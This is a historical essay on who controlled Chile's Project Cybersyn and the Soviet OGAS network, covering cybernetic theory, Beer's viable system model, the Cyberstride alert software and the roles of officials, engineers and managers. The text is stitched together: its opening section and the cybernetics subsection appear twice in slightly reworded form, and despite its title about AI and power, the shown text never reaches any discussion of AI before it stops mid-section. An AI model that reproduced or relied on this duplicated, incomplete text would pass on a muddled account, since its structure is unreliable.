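# Who Governed Cybersyn and OGAS, and What Their Histories Suggest About AI and Power

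## What were Cybersyn and OGAS, and what does it mean to govern such a system?

Project Cybersyn and OGAS were attempts by socialist governments to manage their national economies with computers and telecommunications. Chile worked on Cybersyn from 1971 to 1973 and had a partly working prototype when a military coup ended the project. The Soviet Union planned OGAS, a nationwide computer network, from the early 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet ministries and factories installed thousands of separate computer systems in those years, but nobody completed the network meant to connect them.

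In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at Chile's State Development Corporation (CORFO), wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer for advice on running the industries that the new government was taking over. Beer arrived that November. Under his plan, state-run firms would send production figures to Santiago every day so that officials could spot problems early and act on them. Cybersyn had four parts: a telex network, statistical software, an economic simulator and an operations room. The historian Eden Medina (2012) writes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that the team had working prototypes of all but the simulator by January 1973. The operations room, however, never went into service. The government regularly used only the telex network, as Medina (2014) notes in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*. Officials relied on it in October 1972, when 40,000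 truck owners went on strike and the government had to find other ways to move food and fuel. President Salvador Allende died during the coup of 11 September 1973, and the armed forces abandoned or destroyed what the team had built.

OGAS has a longer and more complicated history. The Russian initials stand for a statewide automated system to collect and process information for accounting, planning and management. The first version was called the Unified State Network of Computing Centres, and the name OGAS dates only from the early 1970s. The historian Kuteinikov's Moscow dissertation, *Проект общегосударственной автоматизированной системы управления советской экономикой (ОГАС) и проблемы его реализации* (Кутейников, 2011), divides the design work into three stages. From 1963 to 1965, a group of scientists under the mathematician Viktor Glushkov drew up a new way of managing the economy,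 and in July 1965 the government's leading ministers sent it back for reworking. From 1966 to 1969, two state bodies wrote their own versions. The scientists resumed work in 1970 and signed a compromise design on 20 December 1980.

That last design called for 200 large shared computing centres and some 25,000 smaller ones by 1990. During the two five-year plans from 1976 to 1985, the state built 21 hub centres, which served a little over 2,000 enterprises and organisations. Meanwhile, Soviet organisations set up 6,900 separate computerised management systems, known generally as ASUs, between 1966 and June 1984. More than 3,300 of these were in enterprises and about 3,200 in government departments. The government dropped the larger project in the late 1980s, when new laws gave enterprises more freedom to plan their own work and personal computers had made the design obsolete. OGAS was one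 of numerous unsuccessful Soviet attempts to build a national computer network between 1959 and 1989, according to Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*.

### Cybernetics and the economy

Both projects took their theory from cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener defined in 1948 as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". The field grew out of wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns, which required predicting where an aircraft was going. Its central idea is feedback, in which the result of each action becomes information for the next. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again, so it can keep the room warm without forecasting the weather.

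Wiener and his colleagues thought the same mathematics could describe a machine, an organism or a society. Beer applied it to companies and defined cybernetics as "the science of effective organization". He also relied on a law stated by the British cybernetician Ross Ashby. It defines variety as the number of states a system can take, and holds that the variety in a controlling system must match the variety in what it controls. Thousands of factories can go wrong in far more ways than a ministry can respond to. The centre therefore has to leave most problems to the people on the spot and hear only about the ones they fail to solve, and Beer based his design on this division of labour.

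Governments had practical reasons to be interested. Chile's existing economic statistics took about six months to reach the people who needed them, so any response could come after conditions had changed. Flores also had a political reason. Beer wrote at length about how to keep a firm stable without taking away the autonomy of its parts. In *Project Cybersyn*, Medina sees a close match between this aim and that of a government that wanted to extend the state's reach while preserving civil liberties.

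In the early 1950s an official campaign in the Soviet press called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience" and an American weapon. The official attitude reversed after Stalin's death in 1953, and in 1961 the Communist Party's new programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help to build communism. According to *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012), scientists tired of political interference liked its neutral mathematical language, while Party officials saw a chance of full control over information without Stalin's violence. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) reports that Soviet economists who took up the theory described the whole economy as "a complex cybernetic system" of interlocking control loops, and planning as one giant feedback mechanism.

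The economist Kenneth Arrow, who sat on an American panel that studied Soviet cybernetics in the early 1960s, remarked at the time that the Soviets were gathering a great deal of economic data but that nobody had worked out how to use it well. Кутейников argues with hindsight that the designers treated an enterprise as a mechanism whose behaviour they could calculate, but that better calculation gave nobody a reason to work more productively. Both objections seem right to me, but they concern only whether such a system would work.

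## What were Cybersyn and OGAS, and what does it mean to govern such a system?

Project Cybersyn and OGAS were attempts by socialist governments to manage a national economy with computers and telecommunications. Chile worked on Cybersyn from 1971 to 1973 and had a partly working prototype when a military coup ended the project. The Soviet Union planned OGAS, a nationwide computer network, from the early 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet ministries and factories installed thousands of separate computer systems in those years, but nobody completed the network meant to connect them.

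In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at Chile's State Development Corporation (CORFO), wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer for advice on running the industries that the new government was taking over. Beer arrived that November. Under his plan, state-run firms would send production figures to Santiago every day so that officials could spot problems early and act on them. The system had four parts: a telex network, statistical software, an economic simulator and an operations room. The historian Eden Medina (2012) writes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that the team had working prototypes of all but the simulator by January 1973. The operations room never went into service. Medina (2014) notes in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* that the government regularly used only the telex network. Officials relied on it in October 1972, when 40,000 truck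 owners went on strike and the government had to find other ways to move food and fuel. President Salvador Allende died during the coup of 11 September 1973, and the armed forces abandoned or destroyed what the team had built.

OGAS has a longer and more complicated history. The Russian initials stand for a statewide automated system, meant to collect and process information for accounting, planning and management. The name dates from the early 1970s; the first version was called the Unified State Network of Computing Centres. *Проект общегосударственной автоматизированной системы управления советской экономикой (ОГАС) и проблемы его реализации* (Кутейников, 2011), a Moscow dissertation by the historian Kuteinikov, divides the design work into three stages. From 1963 to 1965 a group of scientists under the mathematician Viktor Glushkov drew up a new way of managing the economy, but in July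 1965 the government's leading ministers sent it back for reworking. From 1966 to 1969 two state bodies wrote their own versions. The scientists resumed work in 1970, and the developers signed a compromise design on 20 December 1980.

That last design called for 200 large shared computing centres and some 25,000 smaller ones by 1990. During the two five-year plans from 1976 to 1985, the state built 21 hub centres, which served a little over 2,000 enterprises and organisations. Meanwhile, Soviet organisations set up 6,900 separate computerised management systems, known as ASU, between 1966 and June 1984, including more than 3,300 in enterprises and about 3,200 in government departments. The government dropped the larger project in the late 1980s, when new laws gave enterprises more freedom to plan their own work and personal computers had made the design obsolete. OGAS was one of numerous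 unsuccessful Soviet attempts to build a national computer network between 1959 and 1989, which Peters describes in *How Not to Network a Nation*.

### Cybernetics and the economy

Both projects took their theory from cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener defined in 1948 as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". The field grew out of wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns, which required predicting where an aircraft was going. Its central idea is feedback, in which the result of each action informs the next. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again, so it can keep the room warm without forecasting the weather.

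Wiener and his colleagues thought the same mathematics could describe a machine, an organism or a society. Beer applied it to companies and redefined cybernetics as the "science of effective organization". He also used a law from the British cybernetician Ross Ashby, which states that the variety of a controlling system, meaning the number of states it can take, must match the variety of what it controls. Thousands of factories can go wrong in far more ways than a ministry can respond to, so the centre has to leave most problems to the people on the spot and hear only about the ones they fail to solve. Beer based his design on this division of labour.

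Governments had practical reasons to be interested. Chile's older method of collecting economic statistics had a delay of about six months, so officials could end up responding to conditions that had already changed. Beer's ideas also had political appeal. He wrote at length about how to keep a whole firm stable without taking away the autonomy of its parts, and Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, sees a close match between this and the Chilean government's aim of extending the state's reach while preserving civil liberties.

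In the early 1950s, an official campaign in Soviet publications attacked cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience". The attitude gradually reversed after Stalin's death in 1953, and in 1961 the Communist Party's new programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help to build communism. According to Peters's *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (2012), scientists tired of political oppression liked its neutral mathematical language, while Party officials saw a chance of full control over information without Stalin's violence. *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) reports that Soviet economists who took up the theory described the whole economy as "a complex cybernetic system" of interlocking control loops, and planning as one giant feedback mechanism.

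In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow, who sat on an American panel that studied Soviet cybernetics, remarked that the Soviets were gathering a great deal of economic data but that nobody had worked out how to use it well. Looking back, Кутейников argues that the designers treated an enterprise as a mechanism whose behaviour they could calculate, and that better calculation gave nobody a reason to work more productively. Both objections concern whether such a system would work. Someone must also choose its goals, just as someone chooses the setting on a thermostat. Wiener worried about who would have that control. He thought that control over the means of communication was the strongest force pushing a society out of balance, and he had both Stalin's Russia and McCarthy's America in mind.

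### The institutions

Allende took office in November 1970 at the head of Popular Unity, a coalition of left-wing parties, and made nationalising major industries a priority. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over the largest mining companies and 68 other firms. Workers seized some factories themselves, and fewer than a quarter of the firms that changed hands in the first year were on the government's original list for nationalisation.

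CORFO had to run this growing sector, with a committee for each branch of industry, such as textiles or steel. Flores held the third-highest post at CORFO. Inside the firms, the government replaced the old managers with interventors appointed under a 1932 decree. The coalition divided these posts equally among its parties, regardless of the talent each could offer. Medina writes that many interventors were competent, but others were unqualified, some were corrupt, and workers sometimes refused to listen to a manager from a rival party.

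The Soviet economy had far more layers. The Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, settled the largest questions. Below it, the Council of Ministers, the government proper, issued decrees jointly with the Party's Central Committee. The State Planning Committee, Gosplan, drew up the national plans. The Central Statistical Administration (TsSU) collected the figures and ran a network of machine calculating stations to process them. Each branch ministry managed an industry, and the enterprises under it received production targets and reported how far they had met them. The historian Slava Gerovitch, quoted in Reason, compares the ministries to "separate fiefdoms" that did not want to share information or decisions.

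In 1957, though, the government abolished most of those ministries and put regional economic councils in charge of industry. The change broke up established dealings between enterprises that now belonged to different regions, and Кутейников traces the idea of a national computer network to that disruption. A computing centre in each region was meant to send economic data to Moscow and so reconnect the regions. In 1965 the government abolished the councils and brought the ministries back. The scientists had designed their network for an economy managed by region, and they now faced several dozen ministries with their own interests.

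### Authority, resistance and capture

An organisation chart shows formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it often lies with whoever holds the relevant information. If a minister has the right to set any output target for a cement works, but only the director knows how much the kilns can produce, the minister will probably sign whatever figure the director proposes. A computer system that reports on the kilns directly to the ministry could shift real authority there without any change in the law, so the people who stand to lose by it may try to stop it.

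Bureaucratic resistance means delay, refusal, dilution or false reporting by officials or managers whose position a system threatens. In the mid-1960s, Soviet economists asked the Ministry of Defence to open the network it was building to civilian use. The military was getting all the money it asked for, while the economists were getting none. According to Baltic Worlds, the ministry refused, replying, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

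Another response is capture, in which an organisation takes over a system meant for a wider purpose and makes it serve its own. An organisation attempting this may look like the project's most enthusiastic supporter. When the Soviet network project passed to the TsSU in the later 1960s, the TsSU in effect proposed basing the entire network on its own calculating stations.

The hard part of applying either term is establishing motive. The Cybersyn team had to keep reminding Chilean factory managers to send in their daily figures, which frustrated the engineers. Some managers may have disliked the scrutiny, while others may have been busy, in a country short of spare parts and consumer goods. The missing data alone are not enough to tell which.

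### Six points of control

Since formal and real authority can come apart, the question of who governed Cybersyn or OGAS rarely has a single name for an answer. Governing such a system amounts to six things, and different people can hold each of them:

- Setting its goals. Someone decides what the system is for and what will count as success. Allende asked that Cybersyn be decentralising, open to workers' participation and anti-bureaucratic; a finance ministry might have asked for lower costs.
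- Building its model. Someone chooses which features of a factory or an economy the computer will represent. Officials who rely on the model will not see what it leaves out.
- Supplying its data. Clerks, managers and statisticians provide the figures, and they can provide them late or falsify them.
- Seeing its results. A report that goes only to the capital gives the capital an advantage over the factory, even when the factory supplied every number in it.
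- Acting on the results or overriding them. This covers the power to move materials, change a target or dismiss a manager, and also the power to ignore the computer.
- Paying for the machines and owning them. Chile's National Computer Company had four mainframes, all in heavy demand, and its director offered Beer time on one.

A person or organisation can hold one of these points without holding the others. For example, a president may set the goals without ever seeing the data, and the engineer who builds the model may have no power to act on its results. Power becomes concentrated when a lasting change leaves fewer people or organisations making decisions and fewer others able to refuse or reverse them. A new computer in a ministry is weak evidence of this unless one also knows who held the six points before and after it was installed.

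### The evidence

Historians of both projects use state archives, project papers, interviews and memoirs, but in very different proportions. Кутейников studied OGAS through the files of the Council of Ministers, Gosplan and the State Committee for Science and Technology, along with copies of the 1964 and 1980 designs from the uncatalogued archive of a computing institute. He also interviewed two men who took part, one of them a former minister. The main collection on Cybersyn is Beer's papers in Liverpool, and Medina also interviewed Beer, Flores and many of the Chilean engineers.

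A designer's memoir is a good source for what he wanted and how he experienced the struggle. Glushkov dictated his in hospital in January 1982, shortly before his death. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, he describes the rules by which he ran his institute and adds that "they always led to success", which is evidence of his confidence but of little else. The account of the defence ministry's blunt refusal has the same limitation, since it comes from the memoirs of Nikolai Fedorenko, who directed the economists' institute. A ministry's file records what the ministry formally proposed, when, and with which arguments. However, officials wrote those papers for other officials and had every reason to present a departmental interest as a national one.

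The two kinds of source are most useful together. No minutes are available for the Politburo meeting that revived OGAS, but Кутейников could date it to between 28 September and 8 October 1970 by comparing Glushkov's recollections with a declassified decree. The records of the top-level discussions of the first design are closed, and Кутейников concedes that nobody can now fully explain why the leadership rejected it in 1965.

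The Chilean evidence depends more on memory. Beer recalled that when he explained his model to Allende in November 1971 and reached the top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people." Medina warns that Allende's words come from a book Beer published ten years later and an interview thirty years later, though the interpreter, Roberto Cañete, confirmed the account. The story is strong evidence of what Beer believed he was building but weaker evidence of how Allende meant to use it.

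Outsiders who wrote at the time are often the least reliable sources. In 1966 the CIA identified 350 Soviet computer centres that might become nodes in a national network, though the typical centre had one machine and no link to other centres. In January 1973 the London *Observer* reported that a computer system designed to control an entire economy was secretly operating in Chile.

Insiders disagree about how Cybersyn ran. In Beer's design, a warning about a factory went first to its interventor, who had time to fix the problem before anyone higher up heard about it. But Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office processed the figures each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO's control room without notifying the interventors.

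## How did Cybersyn turn factory reports into decisions?

Cybersyn was designed so that each day someone at a Chilean factory would write its figures on a form, and a secretary would type them into a telex machine. Staff in Santiago would punch them onto cards for a mainframe computer, which would compare them with the plant's earlier figures and issue a warning if they suggested a fault. But most of the choices that determined how a plant would look to officials at CORFO were made before the plant sent any figures.

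### Reducing a factory to a few numbers

Engineers had to model each factory before it could join the system. They used "quantified flowcharts", a method that Beer sketched in his notes in November 1971. Gómez-Venegas (2023), in *Frictions*, describes it from a 102-page manual that CORFO issued in March 1973. An engineer drew the plant as a set of boxes joined by flows of material, without needing to know what happened inside each box. He then measured each flow and divided it by the plant's capacity at that point. The ratios showed where the bottlenecks were. In a cotton mill, for example, the spinning machines might be running at full capacity while half the looms stood idle for lack of yarn. Yarn output would then be worth reporting every day.

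The engineer used the flowchart to choose which quantities the plant would report. *The State Machine* (Medina 2005) puts the number at about five per plant, and Beer thought five to seven were enough. They usually covered energy, the main raw materials and the share of employees at work, which the team used as a measure of "social unease". Beer kept the list short because he believed that too much detail made managers worse at deciding. A short list also suited Chile because it had little computer time to spare. At the time of the coup, the state wholly or mostly owned 420 firms, so even full coverage at seven variables per firm would have meant slightly fewer than 3,000 variables.

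The people making these choices were mostly young engineers from CORFO and the state's Institute of Technological Research (INTEC). Tomás Kohn, who was 28 and modelled the textile industry, told Medina that he would contact the interventor and then work with the plant's engineers. In *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, Espejo (2022) recalls that the modellers agreed the indicators with managers and workers, but Kohn remembered no case of workers taking part. Kohn is probably the better witness because he visited the mills himself, while Espejo became the project's director.

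The modellers also had to set a normal range for each indicator. Every factory needed its own flowchart, and Beer accepted that the work was partly subjective. Two competent engineers could have modelled the same mill differently and so given CORFO different pictures of it.

### One telex message a day

Ideally, each factory would have had its own computer to process its key figures. But Chile had only 57 computers in 1971, and a mainframe cost between one and two million dollars. The team settled for one mainframe at the National Computer Company (ECOM) in Santiago and used the country's existing telex network to reach it. This saved money, but it meant that factory figures were analysed in the capital, and managers who could have analysed them on the spot with their own computers had to wait for the results.

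Telex machines were easier to find. Medina reports that the state telecommunications company had 400 in storage that an earlier government had bought but never installed. Gómez-Venegas doubts this, because a CORFO document from April 1973 lists only 265 machines for the whole company. Either number would have covered the hundred or so firms the project hoped to connect. Roberto Cañete, who led the work on the network, sometimes offered factory managers a free telex connection in return for their support.

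ECOM's staff designed the message format. Each indicator had a code that began with three letters for the industry and five for the factory. TEXSAIMPEXISTENPOLSTW meant the stock of polyester at one textile plant. ECOM also supplied a small form for the day's values. Gómez-Venegas conjectures that the plant's production department probably collected the numbers and that secretaries typed them. In any case, the numbers came from the plant itself, so a manager could have misreported them to hide a bad week.

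The messages went to a telex room at CORFO's headquarters, where Isaquino Benadof and other ECOM employees transferred the data to punched cards and fed them into the mainframe. Each firm could send data only once a day, and the queue for ECOM's IBM computer added more than 48 hours, so the system fell short of the real-time economic control described in Beer's early reports. According to Medina, the team moved to a less busy Burroughs machine because of the queue. Espejo says that data and reports still ran a few days late, which the team called "almost real time". This was a great improvement on six months and quick enough to catch a slow decline in output, but perhaps too slow to help a mill with two days' cotton left.

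### Deciding what counts as a fault

A figure such as 80 tonnes of cloth means little to an official who does not know the mill. The software therefore turned output into ratios without units, so that the same official could compare a textile mill with a steelworks. Beer, in *Brain of the Firm*, built these ratios from three quantities. Actual output is what the plant produces now. Capability is what it could produce now, with its existing resources and under its existing constraints. Potential is what it could produce if someone developed those resources and removed the constraints. The ratios are:

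- productivity = actual output / capability
- latency = capability / potential
- performance = actual output / potential

Performance also equals productivity multiplied by latency. Suppose a mill produces 80 tonnes a week, could produce 100 with the looms it has, and could produce 125 with better ones. Its productivity is 80/100 = 0.80, its latency is 100/125 = 0.80, and its performance is 80/125 = 0.64. The mill's manager is responsible for raising output to 100 tonnes with the existing looms, but reaching 125 requires better looms, which are the responsibility of whoever controls investment.

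This division of responsibility depends on the figure for capability, which is an estimate. The following table keeps actual output at 80 and potential at 125 and changes only the estimate:

| Estimated capability | Productivity | Latency | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 110 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The mill makes the same amount of cloth in every row. If the engineer has decided that productivity below 0.75 is abnormal, an estimate of 110 sets off an alert but an estimate of 100 does not. At 90, the mill looks well run but short of investment. A manager therefore has a reason to argue for a low estimate, while an official who does not want to pay for new looms has a reason to prefer a high one.

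In Chile the modelling engineer estimated how much a factory could produce, but he depended on what people at the plant told him. CORFO's 1973 report on the project called workers' experience of bottlenecks and equipment limitations vital to this judgement. Shortages could also make an estimate out of date. When a loom stops for lack of an imported part, the mill's capability, as Beer defined it, falls, but the computer keeps using the old figure until someone changes it. Until then, the lost output appears as low productivity, and the manager is blamed for the country's lack of foreign currency.

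### Telling a fault from a bad day

People would soon ignore an alarm that went off every time a factory had a bad day. To avoid this, the Cyberstride software used a short-term forecasting method that the statisticians Harrison and Stevens published in 1971. When a figure departed from its usual level, the program assessed whether the change was noise (a one-off that would return to normal), a step change to a new level, or the start of a trend.

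The method is Bayesian, which means that the program gives each explanation a probability and revises it as new figures arrive. An explanation gains ground when it predicted the new figure better than its rivals did:

new probability of an explanation ∝ its old probability × the probability of the new figure if that explanation is true

As an invented example, suppose that the mill's productivity has stayed close to 0.80 for weeks and falls to 0.62 on Monday. A one-off breakdown and a lasting drop would explain this equally well, so if breakdowns have been three times as common as lasting drops, the odds are still 3 to 1 in favour of a breakdown. On Tuesday the figure is 0.61. The chance of a second reading this low might be 1 in 50 after a one-off breakdown and 1 in 2 after a lasting drop. The odds become 3 × 1/50 to 1 × 1/2, or about 1 to 8, so a lasting drop is now much more likely. If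 the figure then fell to 0.55 and 0.49, a downward trend would fit better still. The program could therefore need a second or third day's data to recognise a fault, on top of the delay in processing.

The software appealed to CORFO because it could detect a decline before a shortage developed. However, programmers and statisticians had to choose the starting probabilities, which affected how readily the program treated a low figure as a real problem. Consultants from the firm Arthur Andersen in London, led by Alan Dunsmuir, wrote a temporary version, and Benadof's team at ECOM worked on a permanent one adapted to Chile. The temporary version produced its first printout on 21 March 1972, and Beer sent a telex to a colleague in England: "The whole thing was impossible and we did it." As Medina explains, though, this first run only simulated the daily routine. The engineers still had to study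 each enterprise and choose its indicators before the permanent version could perform that routine.

### Which problems stayed in the factory

Beer took his rules for passing problems upwards from his viable system model, where "viable" means able to survive and adapt. He based it on the human nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious thought. The model has five parts, called systems 1 to 5. System 1 is the units that do the work, such as the plants of an enterprise. System 2 carries information between them and upwards, and system 3 is the director of operations. These three handle daily production. System 4 plans for the future and system 5 sets the overall direction, and neither should intervene in production unless the lower three have failed to solve a serious problem.

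A plant belonged to an enterprise, the enterprise to a branch of industry, and the branch to CORFO. Beer thought that each of them should have all five systems. The prototype operated within CORFO, where the committees for each industry counted as system 1, so the autonomy of system 1 meant the autonomy of a committee of officials. The telex network and the computer were system 2, general management was system 3, the operations room and the simulator belonged to system 4, and CORFO's senior executives were system 5. Álvarez and Gutiérrez, in *El proyecto Cybersyn*, match the components to the five systems more loosely. Beer also planned five-part structures for the plants and enterprises, but Medina found that these never came about.

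The alarm that connected the levels was the algedonic signal, which Beer named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. The rule for a factory was meant to work as follows:

1. The software detected an abnormal figure and issued a warning, which only the plant's interventor received.
2. The interventor had a fixed period in which to deal with the problem as he saw fit.
3. If the problem persisted after that, the Cyberstride team alerted the CORFO committee for that industry.
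4. If the committee could not solve it either, the alert went to CORFO's general management. In difficult cases senior officials would meet in the operations room and decide, for example, whether to move resources from elsewhere.

The operations research scientists and engineers set the recovery period separately for each firm. Beer called this "designing freedom". He believed that the right period would give a firm as much autonomy as the stability of the whole allowed, but his model did not specify how long that was. If the period was too long, a shortage at one mill could spread to the factories that used its cloth. If it was only a day or two, the interventor was working under direct supervision, especially when the figures were already several days old. He probably knew about most faults before the computer detected them, since his own staff had reported the figures, so the main effect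 of a warning for him would have been to start the recovery period.

Beer also held that when the needs of two divisions conflicted, one must sometimes give way for the good of the rest, and that only the highest level could settle the matter, whatever the plants did. Such conflicts might be rare in a prosperous firm, but Chilean factories were competing for spare parts and raw materials, so conflicts could have accounted for a large share of the decisions a manager needed to make.

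Benadof recalled that the results went straight to CORFO without any notice to the interventors. If he is right, officials could see a plant's trouble before its manager had received a warning, and the recovery period did not protect the factories. Medina suggests that practice may have differed from the design because the system was unfinished. That is plausible, because sending everything to one telex room was much simpler than timing a separate recovery period for each firm. It would also mean that reporting to the centre was put in place before the protection for factories.

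### The operations room and the simulator

Problems that reached the top were supposed to appear on the walls of the operations room, a hexagonal space with seven chairs. Two screens showed production trends by industry and listed urgent problems, with red lights that blinked according to their urgency. Others displayed flow diagrams, photographs of factories, and charts of actual and potential production. The designers preferred colours and symbols to columns of figures, so that people with little scientific training could follow the displays. An official would have seen quickly that a mill was in difficulty, but would have found it harder to tell whether the problem lay in the mill or in an engineer's estimate of its capability.

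Later critics also pointed out that the room had plenty of equipment for displaying information but almost none for sending out decisions. Espejo partly accepts this and attributes it to the speed of the project's last months. He thinks Cybersyn's real contribution was the viable system model rather than its technology.

The alerts dealt with the coming days and weeks. For longer-term policy, the team wanted a simulator of the whole economy, called CHECO, for "Chilean economy". Ron Anderton, a systems engineer in England, did most of the work using DYNAMO, a tool developed by Jay Forrester at MIT. In such a simulation, a programmer describes how quantities such as wages, prices and stocks of goods affect one another, and the computer calculates their values period by period. A minister could, in principle, try out a wage increase on the computer before announcing it. Chile's planning office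 used input–output models, which describe how much each industry needs from the others, but the Cybersyn team thought these too rigid for an economy whose structure was changing.

A Chilean group under the chemical engineer Mario Grandi checked Anderton's calculations, and the team tested the program on national statistics, where it performed poorly. Beer and his colleagues blamed the delay in the statistics, although a mistaken model would also have produced poor results. By September 1972 they had a tentative model of the national economy, but Beer admitted that "no-one was anxious to place reliance on the results".

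### What was working in 1973

Only the telex network came into regular use. The team finished a prototype of the operations room in late December 1972, but it could do very little. Some participants told Medina that when Allende first sat in one of the chairs and pushed a button, the whole electrical system shorted. But on 8 September 1973, three days before the coup, Allende asked the team to move the room to the presidential palace.

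Cyberstride's state is harder to establish because the two available figures for its coverage are far apart. The team planned to have 30 enterprises online by August 1972. Medina reports that by May 1973 the system included 26.7 per cent of the nationalised enterprises, or more than a hundred. These brought in about half the sector's revenue, which suggests the engineers started with the large firms. But Benadof told Gómez-Venegas in 2019 that the system had handled data from about 20 factories.

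Both figures may be right. The higher one covers firms that the system included to some degree, and a firm could have had a telex link or a finished flowchart without sending in daily indicators for analysis. That figure comes from Allende's message to Congress of May 1973, when the government had every reason to report progress. Benadof gave his number from memory 46 years later, but he ran the office that processed the data. His estimate is the better guide to how many factories went through the whole sequence from form to printout, and it amounts to about one in twenty of the firms that the state then controlled.

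There is little evidence that managers used the results. Kohn wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not "seen a single manager really motivated by the central concept". Juan Francisco Sánchez, who had been an interventor at a large textile mill before joining CORFO's textile committee, remembered the daily telex reports as paperwork that got in the way of handling emergencies. The most favourable account comes from Raimundo Beca, interventor at the electrical appliance maker MADEMSA, who recalled that workers there used the production indices as a basis for rewards and as encouragement to raise their collective output. However, Beca was also the director of ECOM, and the firm stopped its work on Cybersyn when he left.

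The government itself made more use of the data. After the October 1972 strike, CORFO staff compiled telexes from around the country into a daily report, with charts of production, transport and points of crisis, and sent it by messenger to the presidential palace. Its information was only days old, and the reports continued into September 1973. They gave the president's office a regular view of the factories without any of the waiting periods Beer had designed to protect them.

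## Who controlled Cybersyn in practice: ministers, managers, engineers or workers?

Officials in Santiago gained more from Cybersyn than people in the factories did, although Allende had asked for a system that would decentralise power and give workers a part in it. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina 2006) examines how the system's structure reflected the socialist ideology of Allende's government. The people who used the system followed that structure only in part, as the table shows.

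| Point of control | In the plan | In practice, 1972–73 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goals | Allende, in the name of the people | Flores and other CORFO officials |
| Building the model | Engineers together with workers' committees | Engineers, often with managers alone |
| Supplying the data | Each plant | Each plant, if its manager cooperated |
| Seeing the results | The plant's interventor first | By Benadof's account, ECOM and CORFO first |
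| Acting on them or overriding them | The interventor, then each higher level in turn | Interventors on ordinary days, ministers and CORFO during the strikes |
| Paying and owning | CORFO and ECOM | CORFO and ECOM |

### Flores and the leadership of CORFO

Flores had more say over the project than anyone else. His post was the senior position at CORFO most involved in the daily running of the nationalised factories. He got it partly because he belonged to MAPU, a small party of young intellectuals in Allende's coalition. He picked most of the first team from among his friends, and CORFO paid Beer's fee of $500 a day. Flores told Medina that he "didn't need to convince people", because the project cost very little compared with the sums CORFO handled. He was also president of INTEC, the research institute that lent engineers to the project, where he had created the design group that built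 the operations room.

All this made the project quick to start but dependent on its founder, Flores. The team remained marginal within CORFO, and in early 1972 Flores was still seeking support from his contacts in the government. After he became economy minister following the October strike, he began to lose faith in Cybersyn and distance himself from it. CORFO, meanwhile, was making the system a permanent part of its administration. It set up a Directorate of Informatics to connect more firms and make more use of their data, with the support of its president, Pedro Vuskovic, a former economy minister.

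Allende had a smaller role. He approved the project and stated its political aims, but these were less clear than Beer took them to be. Allende told the French writer Régis Debray that his government would always favour a centralised economy and that companies would have to conform to its planning. Officials could therefore cite the president to support using factory data for central planning as readily as to support leaving the factories alone.

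### Engineers, programmers and consultants

The engineers who modelled the plants chose the indicators and how long a manager would get to correct a fault. Few of them saw this as political. Several told Medina that their work was primarily technical, and on factory visits they often hid or passed over the project's political side to avoid labour conflicts. As a result, workers had little occasion to object to a model, since nobody had told them that it might affect who ran the plant.

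ECOM controlled access to the machines. It tried to keep a monopoly on computing in Chile and often refused requests from universities and private firms for more equipment. Its programmers also saw each day's results before anyone else. Benadof recalled that they sent those results straight to CORFO. If so, ECOM in effect decided who first heard that a factory was in trouble, though it had no formal authority over any factory. There is no sign that ECOM used this position to direct production, and sending the results straight to CORFO may have been the simplest way to deliver them.

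The foreign consultants had much more influence over Cybersyn's design than over its use, where they had very little. Arthur Andersen's programmers and Anderton's simulation group worked in England. Beer spent roughly five months in Chile over nearly two years, in eleven visits of about two weeks each. He was the project's scientific director, and Flores was its political director. The Chilean team read *Brain of the Firm* in manuscript and used its vocabulary among themselves.

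They were less receptive to Beer's politics. Some colleagues who called him a genius also found his larger proposals "politically unrealistic". In May 1973 Espejo wrote to him that ideological problems came second in the short term, and that models which solved real economic problems could themselves dismantle the bureaucracy. Beer considered this attitude technocratic and grew increasingly frustrated with it. But it was reasonable for a project director in a country with runaway inflation and empty shops. Beer was usually abroad and could do little except write more reports.

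### Interventors and managers

An interventor could withhold the data Cybersyn needed, though he had no say in its purpose and may not have been the first to see its results. If he did withhold data, the team seems to have been able to do little except keep reminding him. Beca, the interventor at MADEMSA, told Medina that a factory's use of the system depended strongly on the interventor's support.

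Interventors were under pressure from several sides. They owed their jobs to the government and often represented their parties. The Communist Party, a member of the governing coalition, complained that some had simply taken the place of the old managers, with similar houses and cars. Most of the old middle and upper management stayed on below them. *Workers Control* (Zimbalist, 1973), a report on a survey of nationalised factories, found that production problems arose more often where these managers opposed Allende. In such a factory, the daily figures for CORFO might come from the office of someone who hoped the government would fail. Nobody seems to have documented a case of sabotage by telex, but a manager could have obstructed the system just by sending his figures late.

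### What happened to worker control

The original plan gave workers several ways to participate in the system. They would contribute their knowledge to the factory models. Each nationalised factory would have a simple version of the operations room, with blackboards instead of screens, where workers could follow production and take part in decisions. Beer began work on training programmes for workers' committees and asked the folksinger Ángel Parra to write a song about the project for the factory floor. Herman Schwember, one of Beer's Chilean colleagues, later drew the five-level model with a worker at both the bottom level and the top.

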